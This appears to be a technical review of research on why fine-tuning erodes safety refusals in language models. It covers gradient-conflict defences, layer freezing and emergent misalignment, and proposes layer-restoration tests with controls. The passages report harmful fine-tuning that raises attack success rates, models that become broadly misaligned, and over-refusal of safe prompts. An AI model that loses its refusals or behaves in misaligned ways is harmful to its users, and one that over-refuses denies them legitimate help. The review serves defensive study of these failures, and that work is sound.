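Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on harmless data with safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which adds no safety training. SPF computes the alignment gradient from a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass safety checks. If the dot product of the alignment and task gradients across the whole model is negative, SPF finds the main directions of the alignment gradient in each weight matrix and removes the task gradient's components along them. Otherwise, it leaves the task gradient unchanged.

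SPF prevented nearly all the alignment loss in three models. After training on 100 harmful examples, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 95.5% without SPF and 1.9% with it. After training on code, the rates were 28.5% and 0.0%. The gains on mathematics and code were almost the same with and without SPF, so the method probably does not protect refusals merely by slowing learning.

After harmless training, however, the models were safer than before it started:

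| Model | ASR before fine-tuning | After harmful data with SPF | After mathematics with SPF | After code with SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 24.0% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Preventing damage can't explain a fall in ASR from 23.6% to 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to SPF keeping the training steps that happen to help safety and altering those that would harm it, so that the helpful steps accumulate. The table fits this account, because the ASR stays at its starting level when the model trains on harmful data, which offers few helpful steps. But the account also implies that SPF pushes the model towards refusing, as well as removing conflict from an otherwise ordinary run. The mathematics, code and MMLU scores barely changed, but these tests wouldn't show whether the model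 had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

SPF also removes more than the opposing part of the gradient. When its whole-model test detects conflict, SPF removes everything along the chosen directions in every matrix, including matrices where the task and alignment gradients agree. If agreement elsewhere outweighs strong conflict in one layer, the test detects no conflict and SPF leaves that layer's gradient unchanged. The SafeGrad and SPF experiments both used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which rescales each weight's step after the projection. As a result, the weight update may not be perpendicular to the alignment gradient, even though the projected gradient is.

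Zhang and colleagues varied the safety example and the number of directions. Removing about ten directions was enough to suppress almost all unsafe behaviour, but removing 100 or 1,000 began to reduce mathematical accuracy. A single generic refusal worked almost as well as an average over 64 safety examples. These results give some evidence about how many directions matter, but not about which layers matter, because the projection always covered all layers.

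Testing which layers' conflict matters would take little compute. One SPF run on Llama, with a mixture of mathematics and harmful data, took 1.61 GPU-hours, compared with 1.26 for ordinary fine-tuning. Thirty-two runs, each projecting in a single layer, would take about 52 GPU-hours. Another 32 could each project in every layer except one. If the model kept refusing when only layers 10 to 15 had the projection, and stopped refusing when only those layers lacked it, that would be good reason to think conflict in those layers matters. Removing the same number of random directions would be a useful control.

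### Does less conflict predict a better result?

SafeGrad and SPF are both useful defences, but they may work for reasons other than the ones that inspired them. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the premise behind them directly in a much simpler setting. They trained transformers with 3.2 million parameters to produce synthetic coloured five-by-five grids from descriptions and to answer questions about such grids. The joint score was the average accuracy on the two tasks.

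The experiment covered 63 configurations, crossing seven ways to combine the two gradients with three task mixtures and three random seeds. The main analysis compared the final joint score with four measures of conflict taken a quarter of the way through training: the cosine, the conflict rate, the conflict magnitude and the removable energy. No measure had both a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in size and a 95% interval that excluded zero.

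The analysis by layer found one exception, in block 5 of the six transformer blocks, where the correlation was −0.36 (interval −0.59 to −0.11). This may be due to chance, since so many correlations were computed. If the correlation is with the cosine itself, as in the neighbouring analyses by depth, its sign also doesn't fit the conflict theory, because runs whose gradients agreed more in block 5 ended with lower scores.

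Jiang and colleagues then suppressed the conflict with a projection whose strength they could adjust. Full suppression reduced the average conflict magnitude from 0.005 to 0.000 and changed the joint score by −0.002, far less than the spread of 0.037 between random seeds. The conflict also kept returning, and before each projection it was about as large as in runs without suppression.

This is weak evidence against conflict as a cause of alignment loss, mainly because there was little conflict to suppress. A cosine of −0.005 accounts for only 0.0025% of a gradient's squared norm. The whole-model cosines that Yi and colleagues measured on partly or wholly harmful data were ten to thirty times larger. With 63 configurations, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more, so it could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.3. The small models also learned both tasks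 together from scratch, so they had no earlier alignment to lose. Both tasks stayed in the training throughout, whereas ordinary fine-tuning drops the alignment objective.

The audit does show that a conflict score can miss a serious failure. One of the seven methods, based on the SOAP optimiser, never learned to produce grids and had a joint score of 0.271, compared with 0.814 for simple addition of the gradients. Yet its average cosine was 0.002 and its conflict rate 39%, almost the same as the 0.001 and 42% for simple addition. The training loss tracked the final score much more closely, with a correlation of −0.42 a quarter of the way through training and −0.93 at the end. A developer worried about alignment could do a similar check by computing the safety loss on a fixed set of harmful prompts at intervals during fine-tuning, which takes less computation than a gradient.

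### Changing the conflict through the data

Researchers can also vary conflict by choosing different training examples, which leaves the optimiser and the gradients alone. Guo and colleagues extended their comparison of 100 low-conflict examples with 100 random ones to a second ranking method, and to versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training on 256 examples or about 10,000:

| Starting model | ASR before | Random examples | Low conflict, method 1 | Low conflict, method 2 |
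|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples did less damage than random data in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points, but 65% to 86% of the increase in ASR remained. In the sixth, they led to a higher ASR than random data. Guo and colleagues describe the degradation from low-conflict, random and high-conflict examples as comparable, which is too strong, and conclude that conflict isn't the primary cause. Their narrower claim, that conflict is sufficient but not necessary, fits these results better.

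These scores rank examples and don't measure conflict in individual layers. An example can have a low score because its gradient conflicts in a few layers and agrees in others. Testing a particular layer this way would require examples that conflict only in that layer, which may be hard to find because all layers share the residual stream.

If conflict explains only part of the loss of alignment, curvature could explain the rest. Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), a training method that favours weights where small changes barely raise the training loss. With 100 random examples, it reduced the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 63.6% to 32.7%, but that of Llama only from 75.4% to 63.3%. With 5,000 examples, it protected neither model much. This is only indirect evidence that curvature matters, because ASAM is designed to flatten the task loss, which needn't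 flatten the safety loss. ASAM also changes training in every layer, so it can't identify which layers cause the harm either.

### Choosing attention heads by conflict

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test of location because they trained only part of the model. They studied the reverse of alignment loss, measuring how much general ability three models lost when given safety training.

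The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Cai and colleagues gave every head two scores. The conflict score is based on the cosine between gradients for refusals and for exam questions. The sensitivity score compares how switching the head off affects exam accuracy with how it affects refusals. Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST) multiplies the two scores and selects the quarter of heads with the lowest product. It trains only the query weights of those heads, which help determine what information a head picks out from other tokens.

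Cai and colleagues also trained quarters chosen by each score separately, which makes it possible to see what conflict contributes. The table gives the average score on two tests of knowledge and two of mathematics:

| Heads that learned | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 66.1 | 76.9 | 35.5 |
| All heads | 36.8 | 49.9 | 26.1 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 70.5 | 30.9 |
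| Lowest conflict | 60.5 | 73.8 | 33.1 |
| Highest conflict | 57.3 | 52.8 | 25.6 |
| Lowest sensitivity | 60.2 | 53.6 | 32.5 |
| Highest sensitivity | 57.4 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| Lowest combined score | 61.3 | 73.3 | 32.5 |
| Highest combined score | 56.0 | 54.8 | 19.3 |

The quarter chosen by conflict alone beat a random quarter by two to three points in all three models. Choosing by sensitivity alone also worked in Llama and Mistral but failed badly in Qwen. Overall, the combined score preserved ability no better than conflict alone. Its clearest advantage was in Qwen, where the safety score was 81.5, compared with 76.4 for the quarter with the lowest conflict. In the other two models, conflict alone gave slightly better safety than the combined score.

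Cai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the combination is necessary, based on correlations between each score and the ability lost per point of safety gained. These correlations ranged from 0.73 to 1.00 for the combined score and from −0.13 to 0.96 for conflict alone. But each correlation is calculated from four points, one per quarter of the heads, and a meaningless score would put four points in the right order by chance once in 24 attempts. The results for Mistral's lowest-sensitivity and lowest-combined quarters are also identical to within 0.01 on every test. They may come from the same heads or the same run, which would mean there is less independent evidence than the table suggests.

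The Llama runs that trained three quarters of the heads raise a bigger problem for the idea that the damage sits in a few heads. The ability score was 56.0 when the highest-scoring quarter stayed frozen, 57.8 when the lowest-scoring quarter stayed frozen, and 36.8 when all the heads were trained. So freezing either quarter avoided most of the loss, and freezing the supposedly harmless heads helped slightly more. The damage may depend on changes in many heads together, or the run with all heads may have failed for a separate reason, such as training too aggressively for that many weights.

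A single failure also dominates the Qwen results. Qwen usually scored either around 30 or above 80 on school mathematics, depending on which heads were trained, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Cai and colleagues show examples in which badly affected models stop writing out their reasoning and jump to an answer, which could produce this pattern. They had calculated the conflict scores from MMLU questions, so the scores measured conflict with factual knowledge, while most of the damage was to written reasoning. When they recalculated the scores from mathematics problems, the best quarter of heads to train no longer had the lowest conflict score. It had the second lowest in Llama and the second highest in Qwen. A head's conflict score therefore depends on the two tasks used to calculate it.

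The head-by-head map has its highest scores in roughly layers 10 to 25, with lower scores near the input and output. Even in those layers, only a few heads score highly, so averaging over each layer would hide much of the pattern. The map is not direct evidence of where new tasks conflict with alignment, because it shows the combined score, covers only the query weights and omits the MLP parts. The sensitivity term also lowers the score of heads that matter more for refusals than for exam questions. CAST marks many of these heads as suitable for training, even though a developer would want to protect them from alignment loss.

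### Training one layer and freezing others

The simplest way to limit where a model learns is to train only certain layers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Such an adapter can add only one direction to the layer's output, in varying amounts. After training on narrowly harmful data, the model still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

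So changing one layer can be enough to cause emergent misalignment, but this doesn't show that the same layer is responsible in an ordinary run, where dozens of layers learn together. With every other layer frozen, the adapter had to reduce the task loss alone, and it may have learned something that no single layer learns in full fine-tuning. An insertion test differs because it uses the update that the layer learned while all the others were also learning. If one-layer training worked equally well at many depths, it would show that many layers can cause the problem, but not which of them usually does.

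Other experiments freeze some layers and fine-tune the rest. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared the internal states that different prompts produce to find layers that distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They found a small group of neighbouring layers in the middle of each model, which they called safety layers. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserved refusals much better than full fine-tuning did.

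In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for individual weights that matter for refusals but little for general ability. These made up about 3% of the model, and removing them destroyed refusals. Yet limiting how much these weights could change during fine-tuning didn't reliably protect the model from inexpensive fine-tuning attacks.

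These findings are compatible. Freezing a block of whole layers prevents any change in what those layers compute from a given input, whereas freezing 3% of the weights, scattered across the model, still lets training produce compliance by changing the weights around them. It is therefore probably better to freeze whole layers than isolated weights. But frozen layers still receive altered inputs if earlier layers learn, and later layers can override what the frozen layers add to the residual stream.

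Wei and colleagues' result also separates two claims that the phrase "safety-critical" tends to conflate. Their removal experiment shows that the aligned model needs those weights to refuse. It doesn't show that changes to those weights cause the loss of refusals in fine-tuning, which could come from changes elsewhere in the model.

Freezing particular layers gives convincing evidence about them only if freezing other layers works less well. The control should freeze the same number of layers elsewhere, at several depths, and reach the same accuracy on the new task. Otherwise the benefit may come from training fewer weights, which can have a large effect. In the CAST runs, training a random quarter of Llama's heads preserved 21 points more general ability than training all of them.

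### Why success at every layer doesn't identify one

A narrower intervention blocks only one direction in a layer's internal states. Suppose a researcher tried this one layer at a time, from layer 27 to layer 31, and the model gave fewer harmful answers each time.

Some or all of the five layers may not cause the harm. If layer 12 adds a signal to the residual stream that leads to harmful answers, the signal passes through layers 27 to 31 on its way to the output. Blocking it at any of those layers would help, even if none of them produced it.

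Finding that the block worked better at some layers than at others also wouldn't show which layers fine-tuning damaged. A block at layer 27 can miss a signal that layer 29 adds, and a block at layer 31 may come after layer 30 has used the signal. The block works best where most of the signal has arrived and the least has been used, which isn't necessarily at the layer that fine-tuning damaged.

An experimenter can narrow down the source only by finding layers where the intervention fails. If blocking the direction made no difference up to layer 11 but worked from layer 12 onwards, the signal would probably enter the stream at layer 12. However, the same information could lie along a different direction in the earlier layers. The experimenter could check by finding the relevant direction separately for each layer, and by blocking random directions of similar strength to see how much of the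 benefit comes simply from disturbing the model.

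## How to design and read a layer-restoration test

A restoration test examines a model that has already been fine-tuned, whereas freezing layers during training shows what would have happened in a different run. The test needs no further training, only the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning and enough computing time to generate and judge responses.

Interpreting the results is harder than running the test. A layer can seem unimportant when it is restored but decisive when its update alone is inserted, and a hybrid model can score as safe for reasons unrelated to alignment.

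### The protocol

1. Fix the two checkpoints. The aligned checkpoint must be the exact weights from which fine-tuning started. With any other version of the model, the layer updates include differences that fine-tuning didn't cause.
2. Divide the prompts into one set for choosing layers and another for testing the choice. Each set needs harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and examples of the new task.
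3. Score both checkpoints on the same prompts, with the same judge and the same settings for generating text.
4. Build the hybrids. For each set of layers $S$, copy the aligned weights of those layers into the fine-tuned checkpoint and leave everything else alone.
5. Score each hybrid and compute its recovery fraction.
6. Run the insertion test, copying the fine-tuned weights of $S$ into the aligned checkpoint.

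The recovery fraction is

$$R(S) = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{fine-tuned}}{\text{aligned} - \text{fine-tuned}},$$

where each word stands for that model's alignment score. The formula also works with the ASR, because both differences change sign. If the ASR is 5% before fine-tuning, 65% after it and 35% in the hybrid, the recovery fraction is 0.5. A negative value means that the restoration made matters worse, and a value above 1 means that the hybrid refuses more than the aligned model did.

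The insertion test's counterpart to recovery is damage, the share of the gap that the inserted layers produce. Inserting only the fine-tuned layer 20 gives the same model as restoring every layer except 20, so the damage from inserting $S$ equals 1 minus the recovery from restoring all the other layers. Testing each layer of a 32-layer model both ways takes 64 hybrids.

This equality assumes that all the changes are inside the layers. Fine-tuning can also change the table that turns tokens into vectors, or the matrix that turns the final stream into probabilities. The simplest solution is to treat these as an extra unit to restore or insert. The tests also need a rule for smaller parameters. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, used a very similar pair of tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The two tests treated some bias terms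 (constants added to a layer's output) differently, so one test was not the exact complement of the other. They had to check how much this affected the results, and found that the effect was small.

Two hybrids test the code. Restoring no layers must reproduce the fine-tuned model's score, and restoring every layer must reproduce the aligned model's. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, ran a similar check when copying internal states to undo failures caused by typing errors. Copying the states at every layer should have fixed nearly all the failures, but it fixed at least 80% in only two of their five main models, and they treated results from the other three as exploratory. Copying weights is simpler, so a failed check in a layer-restoration test probably means a mistake in the copying.

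The gap between the checkpoints must also be large enough to divide. Suppose a researcher uses 330 harmful requests and restores a layer that has no effect. If the ASR is about 65% and the gap is 60 points, the typical chance error in the recovery fraction is about 0.06. With an ASR of about 8% and a gap of only 6 points, as in Llama after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, the typical error would be about 0.34, so a layer could easily appear to recover a third of the loss by luck. (Both figures treat the two ASRs as independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt reduces the error somewhat.)

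### Reading the two tests together

Restoring a layer shows whether its change was needed for the damage. If the refusals return, the damage could not persist without that change, at least with the other layers as they are. Inserting the layer shows whether its change is enough to cause damage on its own. There are four possible combinations:

- If restoration recovers a lot and insertion does a lot of damage, the layer's change was both needed and enough. This is the best evidence that the damage is in one place.
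- If restoration recovers a lot but insertion does little damage, the change was needed but does harm only together with changes elsewhere.
- If restoration recovers little but insertion does a lot of damage, the change is enough on its own, but other layers can do the same damage without it.
- If both effects are small, the layer probably matters little, although it may still matter in some combinations.

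A researcher who runs only the restoration test can easily miss the third case. Liao and colleagues trained a CLIP model to recognise patterns in financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. They then restored the pre-trained weights of the value and output matrices, which determine what information an attention part passes on. Accuracy stayed at 98.5%, as if those updates had contributed nothing. Yet when they kept only those updates and restored everything else, accuracy was 82.2%, about 0.81 of the whole improvement. They had expected at most a quarter. The MLP updates alone recovered 0.99. Either group could produce most of the improvement without the other, so removing one made almost no difference.

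Papers apply the words "necessary" and "sufficient" to different things, which causes confusion. If restoring layer 20 brings the refusals back, the layer's *change* was necessary for the *damage*. In a paper about refusal, the same result would mean that the layer's *aligned weights* were sufficient for *refusal*. If inserting the fine-tuned layer 20 stops the refusals, its change is sufficient for the damage, and the aligned weights are necessary for refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training and counted the refusals, which tests whether the copied weights are sufficient for refusal. Before comparing two papers, it helps to check which behaviour each claim is about and which model surrounded the copied layers.

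### A worked example with three layers

The following numbers are invented. A model has three layers, A, B and C, and fine-tuning raises its ASR from 5% to 65%. Restoring every possible set of layers gives these results:

| Layers restored | ASR | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0 |
| A | 53% | 0.20 |
| B | 59% | 0.10 |
| C | 65% | 0 |
| A and B | 17% | 0.80 |
| A and C | 50% | 0.25 |
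| B and C | 56% | 0.15 |
| A, B and C | 5% | 1 |

Restoring one layer at a time gives recoveries of 0.20, 0.10 and 0, which sum to 0.30, so most of the damage seems to be missing. In the insertion test, the effects sum to more than the total damage. Inserting the fine-tuned layer A into the aligned model is the same as restoring B and C in the fine-tuned model, which recovers 0.15, so inserting A does 0.85 of the damage. Inserting B does 0.75 and inserting C does 0.20, which brings the sum to 1.80.

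Both sums are correct because the updates to A and B can each stop most of the refusals. Restoring only one leaves the other update in place, which still stops most of them. Restoring both recovers 0.80, far more than the sum of their separate effects, 0.30. A total well below 1 for single restorations, or well above 1 for single insertions, is a sign of this kind of overlap.

Some of the overlap may come from the way ASR counts responses. Suppose the updates to A and B each lower an internal signal by one unit, and the model refuses a request only if the signal stays above a threshold. The two effects on the signal add up. But restoring one unit may leave most requests below the threshold, while restoring two lifts most of them above it, so the ASR barely changes with the first unit and drops sharply with the second.

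A continuous score can detect effects that a pass-or-fail measure misses. For example, a researcher can compare the probability the model gives to a typical opening of a refusal with the probability of a compliant opening. This takes one pass through the model per prompt rather than generating a whole response. In Liao and colleagues' chart experiment, restoring the value and output matrices left accuracy unchanged, but the model's average margin between the right answer and its nearest rival fell from 7.6 to 6.1. The updates to those matrices therefore had an effect that accuracy did not show. A continuous score can't replace generated responses, though, because a change in probabilities may never change what the model writes.

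### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

When effects overlap, the credit a layer gets depends on which layers the researcher has already restored. Restoring A adds 0.20 if it comes first, 0.70 if B is already in place, 0.25 if C is, and 0.85 if both are. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, averages these contributions over every order in which the layers could be restored:

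$$\phi_\ell = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{\ell\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[R(S \cup \{\ell\}) - R(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ layers and $|S|$ is the number of layers in $S$. For layer A there are six orders. It comes first in two and last in two, and it comes second once after B and once after C, so its Shapley value is

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.20 + 0.70 + 0.25 + 0.85 + 0.85}{6} \approx 0.51.$$

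The values for B and C are about 0.41 and 0.08. The three values sum to 1, so they account for the whole loss without counting any of it twice.

A Shapley value does not predict how much a repair will recover. Layer A has a value of 0.51, but restoring it alone recovers only 0.20. Because the value is an average, it does not show that A and B work as a pair, and knowing this matters more to a developer repairing the model than knowing either layer's value. Shapley values are therefore best reported alongside the recovery measured for each set of layers.

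Computing exact values also takes an impractical number of hybrids, because there are about 4.3 billion ways to choose which layers to restore in a 32-layer model. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) faced the same problem in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, when they estimated how much each attention and MLP part contributes to exam accuracy. They removed parts instead of restoring them, and removed only neighbouring parts, at most four at a time. For the 64 parts of Llama-3-8B, that leaves about 250 combinations.

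Their shortcuts work less well for restoration. They stopped at four removals because a model that has lost many parts performs at chance, so removing more reveals nothing. That reason doesn't apply to restoration, because a model with many restored layers is close to the aligned checkpoint and should work well. Considering only neighbouring layers would also miss a pair like A and B if one were near the start of the model and the other near the end.

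A more practical test would divide the 32 layers into eight blocks of four and restore every combination of blocks. That takes 254 hybrids besides the two checkpoints, which means 25,400 hybrid responses with 100 prompts. The results give exact Shapley values for the blocks. The researcher can then test single layers within the blocks that matter.

### Testing whether conflict finds the right layers

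Now suppose that the researcher had also measured gradient conflict in the invented model:

| Layer | Conflict cosine | Recovery when restored alone | Damage when inserted alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| B | +0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| C | −0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Layer C has the most conflict but matters least on every measure, which could happen if it barely changed during training. Restoring the two layers with the most conflict, C and A, recovers 0.25. A random pair recovers 0.40 on average, and the two layers with the least conflict, A and B, recover 0.80.

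The same comparison works in a real model. It needs four kinds of layer sets, all with the same number of layers:

- the layers with the most conflict;
- the layers with the least conflict;
- many sets chosen at random;
- sets chosen so that their combined update norm matches that of the layers with the most conflict.

Random sets of layers show how much a researcher would recover without using any score. Ten random sets are too few for a firm conclusion about a single model, because even if conflict carried no information, the chosen set would beat all ten by luck about once in eleven attempts. That chance falls to 5% with 19 random sets and to 1% with 99. A 32-layer model has more than 900,000 possible sets of six layers, so there are enough to draw from.

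It matters that the random sets consist of whole layers. Liao and colleagues compared their chosen matrices with ten random selections of the same number of individual weights in each layer. Each selection was spread over a very large number of weights, so all ten recovered almost the same fraction of the improvement on the chart task, between 0.554 and 0.556. Results from random sets of layers will vary much more, because a set either includes an important layer or doesn't.

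Matching on update norm addresses another possible explanation, that restoring high-conflict layers may have a larger effect simply because those layers changed more. Liao and colleagues matched the number of weights but let the norm vary, so their comparison can't exclude this. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attention weights in a 13-billion-parameter model had update norms of about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last. Squared norms add across layers, so six late layers could contain about four times as much squared change as six early ones.

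To build the matched sets, the researcher can draw many random sets of layers and keep those whose combined norm is within, say, 5% of the target. With LoRA, the researcher uses the norm of the product of the two thin matrices, because their separate norms can vary without changing the product. If the high-conflict layers are also the ones that changed most, there may be no other set with a matching norm. The researcher can then undo only part of the change in the high-conflict layers, so that the test removes the same amount of change from both sets.

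The likely meaning of each result is as follows:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The layers with the most conflict recover more than random and norm-matched sets, and those with the least conflict recover less than random sets | Conflict helps to locate the damage, and update size alone doesn't explain why |
| The layers with the most conflict beat random sets but not norm-matched sets | Conflict mostly picks out layers that changed a lot |
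| The layers with the most conflict do no better than the average random set, but a few random sets recover far more | The damage has a location, but conflict doesn't find it |
| The layers with the least conflict recover the most | Conflict points to the wrong layers, as in the invented example |
| Every set recovers a lot | The sets are so large that the choice hardly matters, or undoing almost any part of the update is enough |
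| Every set recovers little | The sets are too small, or several layers can each do the damage |

The second result would show that the cosine adds little to what the update norm already predicts, but conflict could still matter. The same comparison can test a better score, such as each layer's contribution to the safety loss, summed along the training path.

The result can also depend on how many layers are restored at once. In the invented example, restoring a single layer gives 0 for the layer with the most conflict, 0.10 for the one with the least, and 0.10 for the average layer, so location seems hardly to matter. The large differences appear only when layers are restored in pairs. A researcher should therefore choose several set sizes in advance, such as two, four and eight layers, and report the results for all of them. Repeating the comparison with insertions also helps, because it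 can reveal overlapping damage even when the sets are small.

### Controls on which layers the researcher restores

High-conflict layers may be adjacent, whereas randomly chosen layers are usually scattered. This makes the comparison unfair, because aligned and fine-tuned layers may be mismatched at each boundary between them. Six adjacent layers in the middle of a model create two boundaries, while six isolated layers create up to twelve. If the chosen layers form a contiguous window, each control set should too. A 32-layer model has only 27 six-layer windows, so it is feasible to test them all.

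Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) provide a good template in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, although they wanted to restore variety in a model's answers, not its safety. They restored the pre-trained weights in one window of layers and compared the result with restoring the same number of layers at the start or end of the model, and with a weighted average of the two checkpoints across all layers.

Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights in every layer is a useful control. If moving every layer partway back recovers as much alignment as fully restoring a few, and hurts task performance no more, the location of the restored layers probably doesn't matter. Both methods should undo the same amount of change. When all layers have updates of the same size, fully restoring 8 of 32 layers moves the weights the same Euclidean distance as moving every layer halfway back.

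Another check is to restore the chosen layers partially, removing a quarter, a half and three quarters of the update, and plot the recovery fraction against the amount removed. If the update causes the damage, recovery should rise steadily. If recovery appears at one half and disappears at full restoration, it may depend on how the layers happen to interact. A sudden jump is harder to interpret because it can come from the threshold in ASR, in which case a continuous score should give a smoother curve.

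It also helps to check whether restoring a layer makes the model more or less safe. *SLDR* (2026) describes a defence that scales layers up and separates those that increase refusal when strengthened from those that decrease it. A score that records only the size of a layer's effect would mix the two. Similarly, ranking layers in a restoration test by the absolute size of their effect could put a layer whose restoration makes the model less safe near the top of a list of repairs.

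### Controls on what the scores measure

Restoring every layer recovers all the alignment and loses everything the model learned. A recovery fraction therefore means little without the share of the new ability that the hybrid keeps, which is

$$\frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{aligned}}{\text{fine-tuned} - \text{aligned}},$$

using scores on the new task. If a set recovers half of the alignment and keeps half of the task, it may only have undone half of the fine-tuning. A set that recovers most of the alignment and keeps most of the task suggests that the two depend on at least partly different layers. A test of general competence belongs alongside these scores, because a hybrid may lose abilities that neither the harmful requests nor the new task would reveal.

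Over-refusal needs to be measured separately, because scores on harmful requests don't measure it. In one fine-tuning run in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), the model refused 100% of harmful prompts, but its over-refusal score on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, rose from 2.8 to 15.6.

Another way to catch this is to restore the same layers in a model whose fine-tuning did no harm. If that model also refuses more, the restored layers increase refusal in general rather than specifically repairing damage. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) included such a control in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. They replaced the outputs of five attention heads, rather than weights, in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice. The same replacement in a model trained on good medical advice hardly changed its preference between aligned and misaligned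 answers.

Broken text can also earn a good safety score, and hybrids are especially prone to producing it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures explicit refusal separately from Llama-Guard's safety rating. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses to harmful requests. In 92% of those disagreements, the response matched no refusal pattern but Llama-Guard rated it safe. The paper counts a response as a coherent refusal only if it matches a refusal pattern and has a perplexity below 50 under the original model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually high for garbled text.

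Safe answers that aren't refusals can still be good answers. In one group of 535 such responses, Lee and colleagues found only one that was degenerate, and two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. It is better to report refusals, other safe answers, unsafe answers and broken text separately than to force every response into two categories. Using only two categories is also a problem when measuring emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir counted a response as misaligned only if it was also coherent, so an intervention that made the model incoherent would have lowered the measured misalignment without making the model more aligned. They therefore also reported coherence, which had not fallen.

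Cutting responses short can also create a false result. Labiosa and colleagues trained an adapter that seemed to improve accuracy on mathematics problems by 7.3 points, but the evaluation had cut off many responses mid-reasoning and scored them as empty. When the model had enough room to finish, the same adapter reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. Researchers who measure how much performance a hybrid keeps on a reasoning task should check how many responses reach the length limit, since hybrids may write longer answers than either checkpoint.

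### Controls on prompts and training runs

Choosing the best layers and measuring their recovery on the same prompts exaggerates that recovery. Suppose no layer has any effect, but each measured recovery varies around zero with a typical error of 0.05. The best of 32 layers would then appear to recover about 0.10. Searching over sets of layers exaggerates the result more, because it compares more candidates. Haseeb and Tahir used 50 prompts to choose attention heads, ten to check the choice and nine to test it. Zong and colleagues added blocks one at a time according to how many of about 30 prompts the hybrid model refused, then reported refusals on those same prompts. Testing the best combinations on separate prompts would show how much of their apparent advantage was due to chance.

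Zong and colleagues also kept only harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the other model answered, which makes the contrast as large as possible. But if the models sample their responses, some prompts will pass this filter by chance, so both checkpoints need to be scored again on fresh responses. The filter also removes prompts that both models refuse, which could show a hybrid losing refusals it should have kept.

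Several responses to one prompt don't count as several independent tests. Haseeb and Tahir generated 16 responses to each of nine prompts for every condition, or 144 per condition. To calculate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew nine prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and kept all the responses to each. In the medical model, replacing the chosen heads reduced misaligned answers by 10.6 percentage points more than replacing random heads did, but with only nine prompts, the 95% interval was wide, from 1.7 to 20.2 points.

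These intervals describe one fine-tuned model. Another run on the same data, with the examples in a different order, might put the damage in different layers. The whole procedure therefore needs repeating with different random seeds for training, not just for generating responses. Lee and colleagues trained three models in each condition, which is enough to notice that the affected layers differ between runs but too few to estimate how often. A set of layers chosen in one run should also be tested, unchanged, in the others.

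### What a careful test still can't establish

Even with every control in place, a hybrid is a model that no training run produced. Fine-tuning changes all the layers together, so a later layer may learn to use something that an earlier one now adds to the residual stream. Restoring the earlier layer removes that input, and the hybrid may then behave badly because its layers no longer work together, which would hide the benefit of restoring the aligned weights. Undoing only one of two updates that partly cancel can also increase the damage.

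Zhao and colleagues suggest that such mutual adaptation is greatest near the output. They swapped blocks of layers in both directions between pre-trained models and versions trained to follow instructions, and found that replacing early or late blocks reduced performance while replacing middle ones sometimes improved it. But in the example they give, accuracy changed by −0.001, −0.002 and +0.003, or one to three questions in a thousand. Differences this small can't support much of an explanation unless they are stable over many repetitions. The idea would be straightforward to test in an alignment experiment, because if two neighbouring layers have adapted to each other, restoring both should disrupt the model less on ordinary text than restoring either one alone.

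Other layers can also compensate for a restored one without any change to their weights. Restoring a layer changes the input to later layers, so their output changes too and may make up for what the restoration removed. A small recovery therefore doesn't show that a layer's update was harmless. The insertion test helps, but the aligned layers after the inserted one may correct its errors and make a harmful update look mild.

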